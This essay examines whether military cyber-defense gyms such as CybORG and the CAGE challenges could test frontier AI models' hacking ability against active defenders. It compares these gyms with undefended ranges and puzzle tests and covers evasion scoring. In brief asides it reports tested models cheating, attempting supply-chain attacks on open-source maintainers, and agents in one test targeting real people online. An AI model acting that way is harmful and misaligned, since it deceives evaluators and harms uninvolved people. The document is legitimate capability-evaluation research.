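# Whether Defense-Research Cyber Gyms Can Be Used to Assess Dangerous Capabilities of Frontier AI

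## Dangerous capability assessment and defense-research cyber gyms

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards it needs. A cyber gym is a software environment in which programs attack or defend a modeled computer network step by step, receiving observations and a numerical score as they go. Defense and intelligence organizations built most of the well-known gyms, mainly to train automated defenders. It is an open question whether the same gyms could also help assess frontier AI models (the most capable current general-purpose models) as attackers.

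Whether defense-research cyber gyms can assess dangerous capabilities has become a pressing question because the strongest models now beat tests without active defenders. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest practice network in every completed run. No security team was watching that network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shorter tests became saturated earlier, meaning that the strongest models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) relays an account from David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that the firm's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Some tests are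 not yet saturated. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once but none in the hardest tier of a separate test.

Meanwhile, defense researchers had been building networks with an opponent in them since about 2020, for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

### What an assessment measures

The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an assessment bears on a decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version over four days in November 2026, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated its cyber capability "Critical", a threshold in the company's own scheme. AISI said its results supported the rating. Switching off the safeguards makes sense because a model that refuses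 to attack gets a low score whatever its skill, and an assessor wants to know what the model could do if the refusals failed.

Assessors have mostly relied on puzzles and practice networks. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI's CTFs involve work such as taking software apart and exploiting security flaws, with clear rules and a defined path to the solution. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or does not.

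A cyber range is a larger environment, a practice network of real operating systems and software where an attacker can attempt a whole multi-step intrusion. AISI arranges the machines and weaknesses in its ranges into a chain, so the model has to plan and sustain a long operation. The chain begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from adapted public CTFs to its own ranges because the CTFs lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

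In April 2026 AISI wrote that its cyber ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. An active defender is a person or program that watches a network during an attack and responds, for example by cutting off an infected machine. Strong passwords and a well-configured firewall make a network harder to enter, but they do not adapt to what the intruder is doing. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software on each machine that detects, reports and sometimes blocks suspicious activity. It counts as an active defender when it blocks an attack, but not when it only files reports that nobody reads. Without an active defender, a careless attacker who trips every alarm can score as well as a stealthy one. AISI therefore limited its April conclusion to the model's ability to attack small, weakly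 defended networks.

### How a gym works

Most agents in cyber gyms learn by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the behavior that earns more. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to B.F. Skinner's experiments with rats, in which the rewards were food and water.

The gym is the environment in which this learning happens, packaged so that any learning program can use it. In a standard example from outside security, the program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and the gym returns the new position and speed of both along with a reward. The format became popular partly because it lets people who understand the application build the environment while people who understand machine learning train the agents.

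A cyber gym replaces the cart with a network of hosts, meaning computers and servers. A red agent attacks the network, a blue agent defends it, and green agents play the ordinary users. Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), in *CybORG*, set out the cycle for what has since become the most widely used of these gyms:

1. Each agent picks an action from the list that its role allows.
2. The gym carries out the actions and updates the state of the network.
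3. Each agent receives a reward and an observation, which covers only those parts of the network that it could plausibly see with its tools.
4. The cycle repeats until it reaches a step limit or an agent achieves its goal. That ends the episode, and the gym resets the network for the next one.

One example is CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest that ran on CybORG. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes its network, which has three sections: user machines, the servers that support them, and the machines that keep a factory running. Red starts with control of one user machine and tries to reach the factory's operational server. At each step Blue chooses one of 145 actions, most of which are the same few operations applied to different machines: inspecting a machine, planting a decoy on it, removing an intruder, or restoring it to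 a clean state.

Suppose Red breaks into a server. Blue sees only what its monitoring picks up, not the true state of the network. If Blue reacts at once, it can simply remove Red. Once Red has full control of the server, Blue has to restore it, which carries a penalty. The episode stops after 30, 50 or 100 steps.

Researchers call Blue's limited view of the network partial observability, and later gyms increase it by design. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) uses CAGE Challenge 4 for its experiments. In that gym, five blue agents each see only their own part of the network, and their alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks. Inspecting a host takes two time steps and restoring one takes five, and the attack continues in the meantime.

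The reward turns the aims of defense into a number. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, give sample values: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Under such a scheme, restoring a healthy machine on a false alarm costs a point and gains nothing. The agent does not simply grab the best immediate reward. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that aims to maximize the expected value of a discounted sum:

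G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, delaying a penalty by ten steps makes it count about a third as much.

Green agents, which simulate ordinary users, matter because a defender could keep attackers out by blocking everybody. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without green agents may learn to do something close to that, defending the network while badly disrupting normal traffic.

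### Simulation and emulation

A gym can either compute a network or run one. Simulation computes the effects of actions from a model, while emulation runs real software on virtual machines. CybORG's designers defined every action twice so that the same agent could work in both. In the simulator an action is a rule: if certain conditions hold, the state of the network changes in a certain way. In the emulator the action is a command, which real security tools execute on virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. (AISI describes its ranges as "simulated networks", but in the everyday sense of a mock company. Because they run real operating systems, they are closer to emulation.)

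Researchers usually choose simulation over emulation for its speed, because reinforcement learning needs a great many episodes. In *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li (2023) reported that agents trained in minutes in the simulated version of CyGIL, a Canadian gym, but took days in the emulated one. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) uses CybORG's simulator because it needed fewer resources, was simpler to set up and scaled well. Outsiders may have had little choice, since the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) lists CybORG's emulator as closed source.

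Simulators gain speed by modeling the network, but this creates a sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in a modeled network and how it performs in a real one. Part of this gap can appear even when agents move from a simulator to an emulator. When Standen and colleagues transferred trained agents this way, 139 of 210 test runs succeeded.

### Who built the gyms, and for what

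Australia's Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group created CybORG. It became well known through the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges, which are run by a working group of the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defense research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The TTCP CAGE working group's *CAGE Challenge 4* gives the purpose as fostering "the development of autonomous cyber defensive agents" and dates the first challenge to August 2021. The fourth followed in February 2024. DST Group's *Call for Submissions* explains that the organizers hoped to attract AI researchers with no security background by publishing the security problem as a ready-made environment.

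The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, runs the British side of this work. Its staffing requirement *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021) calls CAGE a "5-eyes initiative", after the five-country intelligence alliance, and dates its start to early 2020. ARCD was Dstl's own program. It aimed to speed up responses to incidents on military networks by using agents that act without human intervention, according to Dstl's *Automatic Jack* (2021). Two contractors shared the work. Frazer-Nash led the development of defensive agents, and QinetiQ supplied the environments for training and evaluating them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. Dstl also released its own gym, the highly abstract YAWNING-TITAN.

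Militaries are interested in autonomous cyber defense because a ship or vehicle in the field may have to defend itself. Standen and colleagues point out that security experts cannot cover every network, and cannot reach some systems because communications are unreliable or an adversary has interfered. Progress has been slow. In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defense system in operational use. Two years later, with Dstl's program entering its final year, Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) described several concepts as ready to support human defenders, which is still well short of replacing them.

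### A difference in purpose

Hicks and colleagues write that a gym's environment usually includes everything except the blue agent, which defends the network. The attacker, or red agent, is therefore part of the environment, like the servers and users, and the score measures Blue's performance. CAGE Challenge 2 accordingly uses red agents that follow fixed, hand-written rules. One uses prior knowledge of the network to head straight for the operational server, one explores section by section, and one does nothing, to check that Blue can recognize when there is no attack.

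A dangerous capability assessment instead tests the attacker, and the defender, if there is one, is part of the environment. A gym for training defenders needs attackers skilled enough to make the training useful, but it can leave out any offensive technique that the defender doesn't need to distinguish from others. An assessment needs a network where a skilled attacker can use its full range of abilities, and a defender strong enough that beating it is evidence of skill. The CAGE red agents' short list of moves was not designed to reveal the upper limit of an attacker's skill.

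The division is less clean than the stated aims suggest. Lohn and colleagues classed Microsoft's CyberBattleSim and Canada's CyGIL as offensive gyms, and the first published experiment on CybORG trained an attacker. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) has since put language models into CAGE Challenge 4 alongside conventionally trained agents, though on the blue team. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026), by a different group, used the same challenge as its main environment for work on automated attackers. The software can evidently support a capable attacker, but it is much less clear that an assessor could infer from the attacker's score what it could do to a real network.

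One position is that evaluators should keep testing models on undefended challenges and ranges, and build harder ones as the old ones saturate. Another is that they should adapt the defense-research gyms so that a frontier model plays red and is measured by its results against blue agents. The third is that they should add active defenders to realistic ranges.

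## The case for staying with undefended challenges and ranges

The argument for leaving defenders out of a test starts from a simple inequality. Suppose a model completes an attack on some network with probability p when nobody is watching, and with probability q when an active defender is. The defender can block the attacker's moves, evict it or rebuild a machine that it has taken, and very rarely gives it a new way in. So, for the same model with the same time and tools,

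q ≤ p

If a model has almost no chance of succeeding on an undefended network, it must also have almost no chance against a security team. An assessor who sees a model fail on an undefended network can therefore rule out success against a security team without hiring one. There are exceptions, because security software sometimes contains flaws that an attacker can use. Testing without a defender is still a cautious first screen, because it will usually make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice.

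While models were weak, assessors needed little beyond undefended challenges and ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 post about a new Anthropic model, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Adding a security team to tests that models already failed would have cost money without changing the results.

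### One yardstick for every model

Fixed tasks also let evaluators compare models released years apart. AISI does this with its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering software and attacking websites. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, based on timed expert attempts for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 16 minutes.

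Plotting the horizons of successive models gives a growth rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Measuring such a trend requires testing every model on the same tasks under the same conditions.

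Keeping the conditions the same makes AISI's narrow suite better for comparing models but worse for detecting dangerous capabilities. AISI caps each attempt in the suite at 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. It also runs the models in a simple scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what recent models can do. A model that fails with 2.5 million tokens may well succeed with 100 million. An assessor can therefore rely on the inequality between p and q only if the model had enough tokens and a good enough scaffold to show what it can do.

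Separate institutions can also share a fixed task. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack from a given vulnerability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the success rates with 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see which differences between models are larger than chance would produce.

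A fixed task can become outdated even when its scores stay comparable. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that new vulnerabilities keep emerging while software makers patch the old ones. An unchanged score then reflects an unchanged skill, but that skill may have become more or less dangerous.

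### Separating skills, and doing without an opponent

Some of the most dangerous work in hacking happens where no defender could see it. An attacker looking for a flaw in a database program can download a copy and study it in private for weeks. Adding simulated defenders to a test of this work would make the test less realistic, so undefended challenges suit it well. They also help identify which skill a model lacks. A model that fails a whole intrusion may have failed at finding a flaw, exploiting it or planning, whereas a failure on a single puzzle has fewer possible explanations.

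A defender would also make the score harder to interpret. If a model beats a defender, the model may be strong or the defender may be weak, so an assessor would have to measure the defender before interpreting the result. Without a defender, the assessor only has to describe the network.

Fixed challenges are also practical because they need no security staff on duty and an evaluator can run many copies at once. Ghanem explained that AISI committed early to automated evaluations partly because it often gets only a short window with a model before release.

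### From puzzles to whole intrusions

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

The narrow suite, with its lower cap of 2.5 million tokens, is close to its ceiling. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI writes that with no cap on any task, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. ExploitBench is also at its ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against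 Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

AISI's ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and it earns partial credit at nine milestones along the way. Partial credit makes the range more useful as a screen, because an assessor can see how close a failing model came.

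Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

The model failed on the "Cooling Tower" range, which centers on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be luck, but completing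 "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, makes a real improvement more likely.

"Cooling Tower" also shows that a failed test can be weak grounds for reassurance. An assessor who relied on the April result would soon have been wrong about a model of the same name. Small samples add to the risk, because a model that solves a range one time in four will fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

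### Zero Energy

AISI planted a weakness for models to find in each of the two early ranges, so critics could object that they are obstacle courses with a known solution. AISI built its next major range, Zero Energy, without a planted weakness. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can discover and exploit a path through a company network when nobody has deliberately put one there.

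The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders worked out in advance how an intruder might attack and followed many standard defensive practices. The work took five months.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it, though AISI acknowledged that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

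Of the two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even when every strong model solves a range, evaluators can therefore still get some use from it by recording the time and cost of each solve. However, the models did not have to avoid detection in these runs, and a route that is quick on an undefended network may be one that a security team would notice immediately.

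The way the models got in supports the case for undefended tests, because a range with no opponent still brought out a new kind of ability. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach in its ranges before. The range had no planted route, so the models could not have succeeded by spotting one.

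The official reaction also suggests that a result from an undefended range can be taken seriously. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency had reviewed the range's design and knew that no security team was on duty.

Leaving out the defender did not remove every confound. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started from assumed compromise, as if an intruder already had a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. AISI kept internet access off throughout.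 The need for this precaution is clear from its *Incident Report*, which disclosed in August that agents in another cyber test had targeted real people and organizations online.

### How much room is left

AISI spent five months building a range that held up against models for only a short time. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Anyone who wants to keep testing without defenders has to show that evaluators can build harder tests faster than models solve them.

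Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that this is still possible. The firm compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three test suites. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges, sorted by predicted difficulty, on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios that require a model to plan, adapt and recover from setbacks. The Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks in three domains, one of which is evasion (avoiding detection).

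| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber clearly separates the two models: one solved 86 challenges and the other 34, and both left many unsolved. Its difficulty labels are less convincing, because GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on all three lower tiers. A zero in the Elite tier is still informative, but "one tier below Elite" only loosely describes what a model can do.

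Success on FrontierCyber is direct evidence of danger, unlike success on a mock company, because the targets are real products. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (previously unreported flaws). One, in a widely deployed open-source database, let it run its own commands on the server. Another, in a common browser, is weaker evidence because Irregular had turned off a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

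Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, so evaluators can move to better-protected software as models master the weaker kind. They may run out of harder targets soon if models keep improving at their 2026 pace. Still, FrontierCyber has an advantage over Zero Energy because its builders use existing products and do not need five months to construct each target.

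### What a success leaves open

The inequality that makes a model's failures informative doesn't help interpret its successes, because when p is close to 1, q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that solves Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 might evade most corporate security teams, or a competent team might catch it within an hour.

AISI has stated this limit repeatedly. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team to monitor and respond, so AISI says the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. In its post on time horizons, AISI lists "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems" among the questions its evidence cannot answer. It also calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the range required.

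Examining the logs afterwards also does not establish whether a noisy model was unable to hide or had no reason to, because the earlier ranges did not penalize noise.

Unlimited retries distort the assessment further. A model that solves an unwatched range in 3 of 10 independent attempts has about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a patient attacker could be nearly certain of success. On a defended network, the first noisy failure may lead the security team to close the hole or cut off the infected machine, which would make the remaining attempts harder or prevent them.

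Even a failure on the range is only partly reassuring, because the inequality compares the same network with and without a defender, and a range and a real company are different networks. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That leaves a model less to navigate but also gives it fewer ways in. A model that failed there might still get into a real company by deceiving an employee.

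Supporters of undefended tests can answer part of this by testing stealth as a separate skill, as Irregular does. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average evasion score barely changed, while scores in the other two Atomic domains reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. This is a small set of tasks and only one pair of models, but the results suggest that a model can become much better at attacking with little change in its ability to hide, so general hacking ability may be a poor guide to stealth.

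A short evasion task also leaves out much of what makes hiding difficult. AISI notes that its own puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines. An intruder has to stay unnoticed throughout and decide when a faster route is worth the risk of an alert.

Uncertainty about defended networks has also made some people doubt that strong test scores mean much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays one sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This argument is weak because the lack of a catastrophe could equally be due to good defenses, the model's safeguards, or criminals who had not yet learned to use it.

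Evaluators could treat any model that beats a hardened, unwatched network as though it would also beat a watched one. This policy is coherent and easy to apply, and it keeps the caution that made undefended tests attractive. But it can't distinguish among the models that pass. Two models could both solve Zero Energy every time while only one could do it unnoticed, and an assessor who relied on the range would rate them the same. AISI predicted in April that environments without defenses would stop separating the most capable models, and said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

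## The case for adapting defense-research gyms

Defense-research gyms have had an active defender from the start, whereas AISI's early ranges had none. Nobody appears to have argued in full for testing frontier models in these gyms, so the case has to rest on features their builders and users have documented. The nearest published argument is in *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026). *Trident* compares nine security benchmarks and datasets for language models, finds an active defender in none of them, and uses two gyms instead. Its aim is to expose weaknesses in automated defenders, so it does not examine what an attacker's success would indicate about how dangerous the underlying model is.

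### What the gyms already offer

Researchers can use an undefended range to estimate only p, the chance that an attack succeeds without a defender. In a gym, they can also estimate q, the chance that it succeeds against a defender on the same network. They set a seed, a number that fixes the gym's random choices, and start the same network twice, once with a defender and once without.

Estimating q takes many attempts. If its true value is 0.3, ten attempts give a standard error of about 0.14, and a thousand give about 0.014. The simulated gyms are fast enough for a thousand. In CAGE Challenge 4, the TTCP CAGE working group allowed each entry three hours on one modest cloud server to play 100 episodes of 500 steps, or about five steps a second. A frontier model that reasoned before every move would be far slower and more expensive, so some researchers have the model plan only occasionally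 or write a program that plays for it.

Simulated users make an attacker harder to detect. Each user action in CAGE 4 has a 1% chance of raising a false alert, so fifty active users would produce about one false alert every two steps. Users also occasionally let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. A defender therefore cannot treat every alert as an intrusion or assume that a machine it has cleaned will stay clean.

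In CAGE 4, the attacker must also choose between speed and stealth. An aggressive scan of a machine takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. On a range where no one monitors alerts, the aggressive scan is always better because it is faster and being detected has no consequences.

Penalizing the defender for disruption keeps its behavior realistic. Without a penalty for restoring machines, a defender could stop most attacks by repeatedly wiping the whole network, and an attacker's failure would be weak evidence that it lacked skill. Real security teams hesitate to take a working server offline, and a skilled intruder can exploit that hesitation.

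Simulation is also safer. In one of AISI's tests, an attack spilled over to real targets. This cannot happen in a simulator, where "exploit this server" only changes values in a program.

### CAGE Challenge 2

The public contests add common rules and a stock of opponents. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, CAGE Challenge 2 ran from April to July 2022 on the small factory network described earlier. Kiely and colleagues list five kinds of move for Red: find the machines in a section of the network, scan a machine for services, exploit a weakness in it, escalate to full control, and disrupt the machine (called Impact). Escalation always works after a successful exploit unless Blue removes Red first.

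Besides the inspections, decoys, removals and restorations already described, Blue can monitor the whole network at once. Blue can plant a decoy in one step, and Red usually needs at least two steps to tell that the service is fake. The gym also has a green agent, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that its activity creates false positives.

Blue's reward at each step is

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

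H is the number of ordinary machines that Red fully controls, and S is the number of servers. The formula subtracts 1 from H because Blue can never evict Red from its starting machine. B is 1 if Blue restores a machine on that step, and I is 1 if Red disrupts the operational server. The best possible score is zero.

The organizers ran each entry against the three scripted attackers, B-line (direct), Meander (exploratory) and Sleep (idle). Each pairing ran for 1,000 episodes at each of the three episode lengths, and an entry's final score was the sum across the nine trials.

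Kiely and colleagues evaluated sixteen of the eighteen entries, and Team CardiffUni won. Hierarchical reinforcement learning performed best as a class. In this approach, a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a defender trained against it. Ensembles, in which several trained defenders vote on each move, came next, followed by single trained defenders. The only entry without a neural network scored lowest and was too slow to finish the evaluation. Adding the midpoints of the reported intervals gives about −55 for the best entry and −146 for the weakest of those that finished.

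The leading defenders stopped the scripted attackers almost completely. The best result against B-line over 100 steps averaged about −11, and each successful Impact subtracts 10 from the defender's score, so Red can rarely have disrupted the operational server more than once. A stronger attacker could do much better than the scripts.

### One episode through the reward formula

The following invented episode shows what the formula records. It lasts twelve steps, fewer than any episode in the contest. Red begins with full control of one user machine.

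| Step | Red | Blue | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for other machines | Monitors | 0 |
| 2 | Scans a second user machine | Monitors | 0 |
| 3 | Exploits it | Monitors | 0 |
| 4 | Takes full control of it | Analyzes the wrong machine | −0.1 |
| 5 | Scans a support server | Monitors | −0.1 |
| 6 | Exploits the server | Monitors | −0.1 |
| 7 | Takes full control of the server | Analyzes the wrong server | −1.1 |
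| 8 | Scans the operational server | Analyzes the right server | −1.1 |
| 9 | Tries to exploit the operational server and fails | Restores the support server | −1.1 |
| 10 | Scans the support server again | Plants a decoy on it | −0.1 |
| 11 | Attacks the decoy | Monitors | −0.1 |
| 12 | Attacks the decoy again | Monitors | −0.1 |
| Total | | | −3.9 |

If the operational server held a flag, a capture-the-flag test would score this attack as a failure, the same as an attack that never left its first machine. The gym scores this attack at −3.9 and the other at 0. Red's nine steps in control of the second user machine account for 0.9 of the 3.9 points, its two steps in control of the support server for 2, and the restoration for 1.

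If Blue had done nothing, Red could have exploited the operational server on step 9, taken full control of it on step 10 and disrupted it on steps 11 and 12, for a total of −29.9. The 26-point difference measures what this defender achieved against this attacker, which a test without a defender could not measure.

The formula omits stolen data and the time at which Blue noticed the attack, both of which an assessor would want. A spy who copied files from a user machine and left would barely change the total. The total would also be the same whether Blue recognized Red on step 3 and hesitated or saw nothing until step 8. The organizers recorded both sides' actions at every step, so an assessor could recover some of the timing from the logs.

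### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 has a larger network and a team of defenders. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) say they designed it to test whether multi-agent learning works on an enterprise network. The setting is a military base that coordinates drone patrols. It consists of a headquarters, two deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone, and an undefended contractor network. The gym varies the layout between episodes, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone.

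Red starts on a random machine in the contractor network and always keeps a foothold there. It can have one agent in each zone. Its moves resemble those in CAGE 2, with additions such as probing for decoys, degrading a service without stopping it, and withdrawing from a machine. Moves now take time, and an exploit takes four steps. Blue can also block traffic between zones, but this may cut off legitimate users.

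An episode lasts 500 steps and passes through three phases: planning, a mission that depends on deployed network A, and a mission that depends on network B. Blue loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, when they use a service that Red has compromised, and when Red carries out an Impact. The penalties during mission A are:

| Event | Operational zone A | Restricted zone A | Either zone of network B | Headquarters | Contractor network |
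|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact, or use of a compromised service | −10 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| User cannot work | −10 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| User cannot reach a service | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The phases reward an attacker that plans ahead. Before mission A, Blue loses one point for an Impact in operational zone A. Once the mission begins, Blue loses ten, but network policy then cuts the zone off from all other zones, so an attacker does best by getting in early and waiting. During mission B, the ten-point penalties move to operational zone B.

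*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit by Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), found that the simulator also deducts one point each time Blue orders a restoration, a penalty missing from the published tables. These deductions made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, a well-known entry that represents the network as a graph.

The organizers ranked entries by their average total reward over 100 episodes against a single scripted attacker. For each machine, this attacker tracks how far its intrusion has gone and picks its next move at random using fixed probabilities. Of the fourteen entries on the leaderboard, the winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up scored −118.46. A defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68.

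Hand-written rules won CAGE Challenge 4. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes KEEP, which finished fifth with −193.68, as the best entry not based on such rules. The security firm PUNCH Cyber took third and fourth place with a simple loop that analyzes each machine in turn and restores any that look infected, according to its *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions*. The firm also trained a defender by reinforcement learning, which scored −1,113.1 and would have placed eleventh. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that heuristics also produced the top solutions in CAGE Challenge 3.

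### Putting the model in the attacker's seat

To turn such a contest into a dangerous capability assessment, an evaluator would first have the tested model play Red instead of the scripts. Several research groups have already used language models to direct Red in CAGE 4. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, for instance, a language model set the strategy every 20 steps while a trained program chose the individual moves.

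There has also been a contest for attackers. In 2025 the AICA Challenge asked entrants to submit an agent that could steal data from a simulated network (*Scenarios*, 2025). Only one team met all the conditions, and its agent used language models to make decisions (*Results*). The format evidently works for attackers, but one qualifying entry gives almost no basis for comparison.

An evaluator would still have to build a fair interface. In CAGE 4 the simulator silently discards any move an agent sends while its previous move is still running. The scripted attacker checks whether it is busy and waits, but the standard observation for learning programs does not include that information. A model that kept sending moves during a four-step exploit would lose them and look less capable than it is. Rice and colleagues recommend that the simulator return an error and show agents when they are busy.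 Either change would be small, and an assessment would need at least one, because developers may release a model with too few safeguards if it seems too weak to be dangerous.

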